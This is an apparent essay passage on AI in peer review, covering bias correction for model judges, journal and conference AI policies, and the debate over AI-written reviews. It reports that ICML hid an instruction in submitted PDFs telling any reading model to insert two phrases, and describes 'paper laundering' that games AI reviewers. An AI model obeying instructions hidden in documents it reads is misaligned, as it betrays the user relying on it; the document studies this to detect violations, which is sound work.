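The bad report leaves out the only serious objection. Given the rates in the good report and a starting risk of 30%, a paper that receives such an objection has about a 56% chance of a serious flaw, so the review is evidence against the paper even before anyone checks Lemma 3. Checking whether the lemma assumes that *n* is at least 2 takes a minute. The good report also makes clear that the model never saw the appendix, and it mentions the referee role but doesn't present it as a qualification.

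Authors have little reason to volunteer a report like this, because a worse one makes their work look better. Editors and readers will probably have to ask for it.

Someone who cites a model's review as evidence against a paper can rely less on the model's error rates, because a person can check a specific objection, such as a wrong sign in equation 7. Once someone has confirmed the objection, it no longer depends on the model's reliability. The report should therefore quote the objection in full and say who confirmed it. A review that raises no objections contains nothing comparable to check, so its value depends heavily on the model's track record.

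### When a model also does the marking

Many studies of AI reviewers use models as judges, and the judges' mistakes can distort the published rates. A judge's accuracy consists of its sensitivity, the share of real cases it recognises, and its specificity, the share of non-cases it rejects.

If θ is the true rate, the judge will on average report an apparent rate of

θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

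Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which its authors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Kim, Yoon and colleagues used this correction when they measured how often two reviewers of a *Nature*-family paper make the same criticism. Their judge, GPT-5.4, had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on 164 pairs of criticisms labelled by people. If it marked 5% of pairs as matches, the corrected rate would be (0.05 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 2.1%. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, about 31 of the 50 marked matches would be mistakes.

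The correction can also raise a rate. With this judge, apparent rates below about 20% are too high and those above are too low, so an apparent 50% becomes about 56%. For an apparent rate below 3.2%, the correction produces a negative number, which researchers normally report as zero.

When the true rate is low, a small error in the judge's measured accuracy can change the corrected rate a lot. In the example, the corrected rate would be 1.0% if the specificity were 95.8% instead of 96.8%, and 3.3% if it were 97.8%. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had their judge compare 65,704 pairs and estimated the overlap between an AI reviewer and a human one at 5.1%, but the 95% interval still runs from 0.3% to 9.0%. The interval allows for uncertainty about the judge as well as differences between papers.

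Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for such intervals. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

where *p* is the apparent rate among *n* judged items, *q*₁ is the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. People have labelled *m*₁ real cases and *m*₀ non-cases to estimate these two. Judging more items shrinks only the term with *n*. When θ is small, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the term with *m*₀, so the best use of extra human effort is to label more non-cases.

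Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a judge that had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. An ordinary 95% interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. But a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone only if both are above about 85%, even with an unlimited number of judged items. None of the judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was good enough to improve on the human labels.

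The correction assumes that the human labels are true and that the judge is equally accurate on the labelled examples and on the items in the study. It still works if real cases are more common in one set than in the other, but it fails if people label blatant errors and the judge must recognise subtle ones. A similar problem arises when a study compares two reviewers, because the judge may recognise errors more easily in one reviewer's short, numbered points than in the other's long paragraphs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers justify using a single set of labelled examples for all the models they compare. Its checklist also asks them to state whether a rate is raw or corrected, how accurate the judge is, and what kinds of randomness the interval covers.

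### What journals and conferences allow

Before using a model to review someone else's unpublished paper, a reviewer must check whether this is allowed. Confidentiality is the most common obstacle. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, from a committee of medical journal editors, tells reviewers to follow the journal's policy or ask permission, and warns that confidentiality may rule out uploading the manuscript. According to Panda (2026), *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve a report they have written themselves but doesn't let them share the manuscript with an AI tool. ISCA, a computer-architecture conference, bans any AI help with reviews. Besides the usual concern about leaks, its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* notes that reviewers are supposed to destroy their copies of submissions, which would be hard to enforce once an AI tool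 has one.

Other venues focus on disclosure. The American Astronomical Society bars referees from using any model that might train on what they upload, but accepts some uses of other models, such as reviewing a paper's accompanying source code. AAS Journals' *Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Refereeing* asks referees to declare where and why they used a model and to identify any suggestion that came directly from it. This is more informative than a general statement about AI use because the author and editor can see which objections need extra checking. In 2026, ICLR allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output.

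*Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) describes the AI policy of PREreview, a website where people publish reviews of preprints. A review disclosed as AI-supported carries an "AI-supported review" label near the top and does not count towards the reviewer's public record of work. The policy forbids reviewers from giving a model an entire preprint and asking for a review. They needn't declare occasional help with a few sentences, partly because readers might hold the declaration against people who are not writing in their preferred language. The label discloses only that the reviewer used AI, whereas a full report would also include details such as the model, the prompt and the number of runs.

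Rules also change quickly. In 2025 NeurIPS told reviewers not to share submissions with any model. In 2026 it built a model into its reviewing site for an experiment that randomly assigns each of a participant's papers to no assistance, open-ended use or guided use.

#### ICML's two policies

In 2026 ICML had two policies for reviewers. The conservative one prohibited language models. The permissive one let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, provided the model's operator did not train on the data and kept it only for a limited time. Even under the permissive policy, reviewers could not ask a model for a paper's weaknesses, points to raise or questions for the authors, so neither policy allowed adversarial review by a model. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers.

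*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF telling any model that read it to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. This exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. A person checked every case. ICML then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers, who had been required to review in order to submit their own work. The organisers calculated that the chance of even one false accusation was 1 in 10,000.

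The method probably missed most violations. It caught only people who gave a model the PDF and pasted in the result, and the trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period. In the survey by Kim, Deng and colleagues, more than a fifth of the reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Software that detects AI-written text would flag more reviews, but it often wrongly flags polished human writing.

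ICML also assigned some reviewers and papers to the policies at random. The two groups of papers had almost the same acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) and average scores (3.31 and 3.32). Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Rule-breaking is unlikely to have hidden a large effect, since 91.5% of surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used a model, about four times the share under the conservative one. But the experiment tested a policy that allowed help with reading and wording, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if models supplied the criticisms.

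### Should models write reviews at all?

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write paper reviews. They say any system that does must preserve the variety of opinion that several experts provide, and must not let authors raise their scores without improving the science. They found that AI reviews resemble one another too closely to meet the first condition.

To test the second condition, Baumann and colleagues gave a model each paper's source file and AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper. No person checked the rewrites. AI reviewers gave the rewritten papers higher scores, but the papers also became more alike. Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" and point out that it breaks no current conference policy, since authors may use AI to improve their writing. Even a system that met both conditions would leave open questions, such as who is accountable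 when a review is wrong. They also cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

Others would accept AI reviews alongside human ones. Kim, Yoon and colleagues call current AI reviewers complements to human reviewers, not substitutes. Their results suggest that replacing one of three human reviewers with a model would reduce the variety of criticisms only a little, while replacing all three would reduce it a lot. AI reviewers often repeat one another, but an AI reviewer's criticisms matched a human's only slightly more often than two humans' criticisms matched each other (5.1% of pairs compared with 3.4%). The 5.1% figure is uncertain, so replacing even one reviewer could reduce variety somewhat more than it appears. And if every paper at a conference had the same AI reviewer, that reviewer would tend to miss the same kinds of problems in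 all of them, so the human reviewers would still matter.

The objection about gaming is strongest when an AI score helps decide whether a paper is accepted. AAAI-26 avoided some of this problem by leaving scores and recommendations out of its AI reviews. An author who wants private feedback on a draft has nothing to gain by fooling the reviewer, has consented to the upload, and is well placed to dismiss bad objections. Even Sansing, who opposes publishing reviews that a model wrote from a whole preprint, says that authors who want an AI review can prompt one themselves. If the author later cites a clean review in public, the incentive to game the review returns, and it then matters how many versions the model reviewed.

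A model can also comment on the reviews instead of the paper. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. Kim, Deng and colleagues report that the revised reviews were longer and that blinded evaluators found them more informative. The human reviewer still decides what is wrong with the paper, so this use largely avoids the concerns about variety and gaming. The ICLR study is a good example of the rigorous tests of specific tools on specific tasks that Baumann and colleagues call for.

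*AI for Auto-Research*, which surveys the field up to June 2026, concludes that AI use in research is becoming a problem of governance, including disclosure and responsibility, rather than of detection. ICML's experience supports this, because even an elaborate trap probably missed most violations. A disclosure rule is no easier to enforce than a ban, but a reviewer who is allowed to use a model has less reason to hide it. An editor who knows which objections came from the model can also have someone check them.
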